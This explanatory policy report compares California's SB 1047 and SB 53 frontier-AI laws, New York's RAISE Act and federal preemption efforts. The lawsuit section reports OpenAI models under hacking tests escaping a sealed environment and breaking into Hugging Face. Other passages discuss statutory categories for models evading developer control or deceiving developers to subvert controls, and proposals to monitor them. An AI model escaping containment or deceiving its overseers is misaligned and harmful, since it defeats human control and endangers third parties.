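Newsom did not cite the protocol as a reason for his veto. He wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted", with clear and enforceable consequences for bad actors. He did not mention the audits, the shutdown duty or the Attorney General's powers. He also rejected OpenAI's main argument, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act, provided it was based on evidence and science.

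### The working group

In the same month, Newsom asked three academics to advise the state: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Their group published a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in March 2025 and the final version in June (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025). The report took no position on any bill. It recommended "trust but verify", an approach in which companies publish how they manage risk and outsiders check what they publish.

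The group noted that many companies already had safety frameworks with thresholds meant to trigger action, and said only time would show whether these led to real accountability. Companies were still secretive about their practices. In a 2024 index, the major developers scored an average of 47% for openness about risks and 31% for safeguards. The group wanted companies to disclose more about safety, security and pre-release testing, including how much access outside testers had and whether the developer paid them.

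Because transparency often "requires supplementary verification mechanisms", the California Report on Frontier AI Policy also recommended protection for whistleblowers, legal protection for outside researchers who test models, and a system for reporting incidents. As warnings, it cited tobacco companies that had suppressed independent research and oil companies that had withheld their own findings on climate change. None of its eight principles called for a new duty of care or a shutdown requirement.

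The group agreed that developers now needed less computing power to reach a given level of performance, which supported Newsom's point about small models. But it also found that the evidence of danger had grown since the veto. For example, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test.

### SB 53 beside SB 1047

Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025. On 9 July, three weeks after the group's final report, he announced amendments that made it a transparency law for the largest AI companies. His statement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, credited the group's recommendations. The law, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026.

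SB 53's central requirement is a "frontier AI framework". AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), which reproduces the law's text, gives the definition as "documented technical and organizational protocols" to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. SB 1047 and Anthropic's announcement of its RSP had used almost the same phrase. This time the legislature acknowledged in the law itself that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" such frameworks as a best practice, but found that not all of them reported enough.

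| | SB 1047, enrolled | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and of very large fine-tuned versions | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning; most duties only for those with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Required document | A protocol, in place before training, whose protections amount to reasonable care | A published framework describing the company's approach to ten topics |
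| Changes to it | Published within 30 days | Published within 30 days, with a justification |
| Harm in view | Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from listed causes, or a comparably grave harm | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident from listed causes |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
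| Penalties | Up to 10% of computing cost, then 30%, and only with harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, with no harm needed |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees whose job concerns the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Duty of reasonable care | Yes | No |
| Ban on releasing a dangerous model | Yes | No |
| Full shutdown | Required capability | No |
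| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No |

Newsom's complaint about size also applies to SB 53. The law keeps the 10^26 figure and adds a revenue test, so it fully covers fewer companies than a computing-power test alone would. A start-up with $400 million in revenue could train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations without needing a safety framework. It would still have to publish basic facts about the model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements, but the penalty clause applies only to large developers. The legislature conceded that smaller companies' models might become dangerous and that it might then need another law. Each year the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions.

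The ten topics in a large developer's framework are how it approaches:

- using national and international standards and industry best practices
- setting and testing capability thresholds for catastrophic risk
- applying safeguards according to the results
- reviewing those results and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
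- updating the framework
- securing unreleased model weights
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- governing itself so that staff carry out these processes
- managing the risks of its own internal use of models, including a model that gets around oversight

SB 53 requires frameworks to cover largely the same topics as the ones the leading companies had already published. Capability thresholds, which the enrolled SB 1047 never mentioned, are now part of California law. But SB 53 requires a company to describe its approach without setting a standard for how good it must be. It has no equivalent of SB 1047's two most demanding requirements, that protections amount to reasonable care and that commitments be specific enough for a third party to check.

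SB 53 went further than SB 1047 on two points. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries, normally every three months, of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results whenever it releases a new model.

### What counts as a catastrophe

SB 53 covers three ways a model could cause a catastrophe. It could give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It could carry out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft with no meaningful human supervision. It could also evade the control of its developer or user, a danger SB 1047 did not list separately.

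SB 53's financial threshold is twice as high as SB 1047's, and the damage must come from a single incident. The $600 million fraud that would have been a critical harm under SB 1047 would not qualify. The attack on the water utilities, in which a gang used a model's instructions to do $700 million of damage, would not qualify even if the damage were $7 billion, because SB 53 counts a cyberattack only if the model acts almost entirely alone.

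On the exclusion for public information, however, SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047. A developer can ignore the risk from information available elsewhere only if a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model) provides it "in a substantially similar form". A developer therefore cannot point to a small free model that gives the same answer, as it could have under SB 1047. The wording also helps the state in the case of the student and the pathogen, since a textbook does not contain similar advice on one student's failed experiment.

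### Penalties and whistleblowers

For a developer that spent $150 million on computing, the maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million under SB 53, compared with $15 million under SB 1047. But SB 53 drops SB 1047's requirement that the Attorney General show harm. A company that finishes a promised test three days late has failed to comply with its own framework and could owe a penalty, though the amount depends on how serious the violation is.

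Under SB 53, the Attorney General can get only a penalty against a developer. The law does not provide for court orders against developers, except in whistleblower cases. SB 1047, by contrast, would have allowed an order but no fine for a harmless breach.

SB 53's whistleblower rules protect covered employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The rules cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in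 place, and contractors gain no new protection.

### What the law left out

*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the law's weakness to lobbying by the technology industry. *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, by the law firm Steptoe, notes that the law lacks a "kill switch" and third-party audits, both of which earlier proposals had included. The duty of care survives only in the findings, where the legislature wrote that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care".

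The advocacy group ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that the state had no systematic way to verify compliance and would have to rely on the press, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. It quoted Newsom as saying that the law "does a little, not enough". A year later he had moved some way towards adding what the law lacked by signing an order calling for research into a kill switch for rogue AI agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. In February 2026, Wiener said he expected audits to return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

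### Close to Anthropic's proposal of July 2024

In its letter to the legislature, Anthropic had wanted the state to require a plan, leave its contents to the company, and punish companies that had no plan, lied about it or failed to carry it out. SB 53 does this almost exactly. In 2024 Wiener had granted eight of Anthropic's requests only partly or not at all, and SB 53 settles seven of them in the company's favour:

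- It has no checks on cloud customers.
- It has no catch-all category of harm.
- It allows 15 days for most incident reports.
- It excludes contractors from the new whistleblower rules.
- It exempts lawful activity of the federal government.
- It gives courts no power to order the deletion of a model.
- It limits penalties to failures to publish, report, tell the truth or follow the framework.

The eighth request was to protect whistleblowers only when they report false statements or breaches of the company's plan, but SB 53 also protects them when they report danger.

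SB 53 omits the other half of Anthropic's proposal, shared liability for developers with poor protocols, and leaves existing negligence law as it was. An injured person could still use a company's framework as evidence, but no statute makes its quality a factor in the case. SB 53 is therefore weaker than Anthropic's proposal, which critics had described as an attempt to weaken SB 1047.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. According to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the company preferred federal rules but argued that AI would keep advancing before Washington agreed on them. Anthropic praised the law for requiring disclosure instead of prescribing technical measures. Meta, which had fought SB 1047, called SB 53 a positive step towards balanced regulation.

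OpenAI's position is less clear. In an August 2025 letter, it asked Newsom to align state rules with federal and international ones. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* (2026) points out that the letter did not mention SB 53, so it is better evidence of a general preference for alignment than of opposition to this law.

A year later OpenAI said it supported the law and wanted it strengthened. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* called this a "surprising 180" and said OpenAI had opposed the bill in 2024, although the bill it opposed that year was SB 1047. OpenAI wanted the state to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security, as its own models had done a month earlier.

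### Following the framework and rewriting it

A large developer must now "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. Before 2026, nobody could have penalised Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind simply for ignoring a promise in its framework. A company can still change a promise if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. No official has to approve the change or judge the reasons.

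In February 2026, eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic became the first company to test the law's rule on changing safety policies when it dropped its unconditional pledge to pause if safeguards fell behind. It published the new policy and explained the change, which is all the law requires. By July, Anthropic's policy had reached version 3.4, so the leading companies' legal duties can change several times a year without any decision by the state.

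The 30-day period means a company could adopt a looser rule on 1 March and publish it on 30 March. In between, the public would be reading a document the company no longer followed. If the company told anyone during those weeks that it complied with its published framework, it might be making a false statement, so a careful lawyer would advise it to publish the change before adopting it.

OpenAI's case raised a different problem because the company had two documents. In May 2026 it published a Frontier Governance Framework while keeping its Preparedness Framework. The new framework sorts risks into cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and assigns each new model a level from one to three in each category. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026),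 relaying a Fortune report, says the group found no published levels for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI denied breaking the law. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the basis of its approach. It said the newer document explained how its practices met regulatory requirements. The Midas Project replied that the Preparedness Framework has no separate assessment for loss of control.

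The Midas Project has the stronger argument if OpenAI never assigned the levels, because the law requires a company to do what its framework says. If OpenAI assigned them but kept them private, the case is less clear. A large developer must publish "summaries" of its assessments and their results, and a summary without the rating is thin, but the law does not say how much a summary must contain. If each release counts as one violation, OpenAI could owe at most $3 million. It could avoid the problem in future by deleting the levels from its framework and publishing a reason.

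SB 53 therefore gives companies the same incentive to promise less that SB 1047 would have given them, but without the reasonable-care test that might have limited it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, says the level of detail required in frameworks is among the choices California still has to make. It defends the law's design as a way to gather evidence for later laws, and accepts that the state needs a stronger system for checking what companies tell it. This argument is reasonable for a first law, but its writers were hardly neutral, since several had worked on the report that inspired SB 53 and one, Cuéllar, has since joined Anthropic.

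### The lawsuit against OpenAI

The first large case against a frontier developer came in November 2026 and appears to rest on older law. In July, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability had found a previously unknown flaw in a server, reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed, and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in August. At the end of September, the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced a subpoena and said the department was also monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law.

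On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable", given that OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). His grounds were public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

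SB 53 fits these facts badly. Most kinds of "critical safety incident" require death, injury or a catastrophe, and the attack on Hugging Face caused none of these. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to subvert its controls, but the deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it and must show a materially greater catastrophic risk. The state could perhaps have argued that OpenAI broke its own framework or misled the public about its precautions. But it would have won at most $1 million for each violation, whereas under the Unfair Competition Law a judge can order a company to change what it does.

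Bonta's complaint is essentially that OpenAI was careless in testing a dangerous model. SB 1047 would have addressed that directly, since it would have required reasonable cybersecurity before training and reasonable care throughout. He now has to make the same accusation under laws not written with AI in mind. As of early December 2026, no penalty under SB 53 had been publicly reported.

### New York's RAISE Act

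New York's bill was initially closer to SB 1047. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have required a "safety and security protocol", banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. SB 1047 would have allowed the same penalties for a model just above its cost threshold.

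Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. The amendments replaced the ban with a requirement to publish a framework like California's, adopted the $500 million revenue test, and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois went further by adding an audit requirement, but its law also builds on the company's published framework. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three states by the conservative think tank AEI, called mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, found that the strictest state bills had failed while modest ones "that mirror industrial practice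 have become law".

### Federal attempts to override the states

By December 2026, none of the federal government's several attempts to displace laws like SB 53 had become a statute. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 then set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and denied some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considered onerous.

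Federal pressure on the states had some effect. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill much like SB 53, which required published safety plans and incident reports. The bill had cleared a House committee unanimously but died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on suits brought by xAI and the Justice Department. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules implicitly override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict.

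Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports the main objection, that a president or an agency cannot cancel a state law without an act of Congress. That is broadly right, although an agency with power from Congress can sometimes override state law through binding rules, which do not include policy statements.

The most serious threat to SB 53 is a bill in Congress. The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, covers the same models as SB 53, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, which make up most of SB 53. Because the bill bars only "new" obligations, SB 53 might remain in force, but California probably could not add the audits it left out.

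On 19 November Trahan published an outline that changes this clause into a floor, so that state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force. She had not released the full text. The industry wants uniformity. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, the head of a technology trade association, told a panel in December that the real question was whether there was "a harmonized national approach or not". Under a floor, companies could still face different rules in different states.

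The November elections made a federal floor more likely than a federal ban on state rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the Democrats at least 259 seats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. They would be four votes short of the 60 that most bills need in the Senate, and well short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a veto by Trump. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. It also lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equally strict federal standard on incident reporting in place of compliance with the state's.
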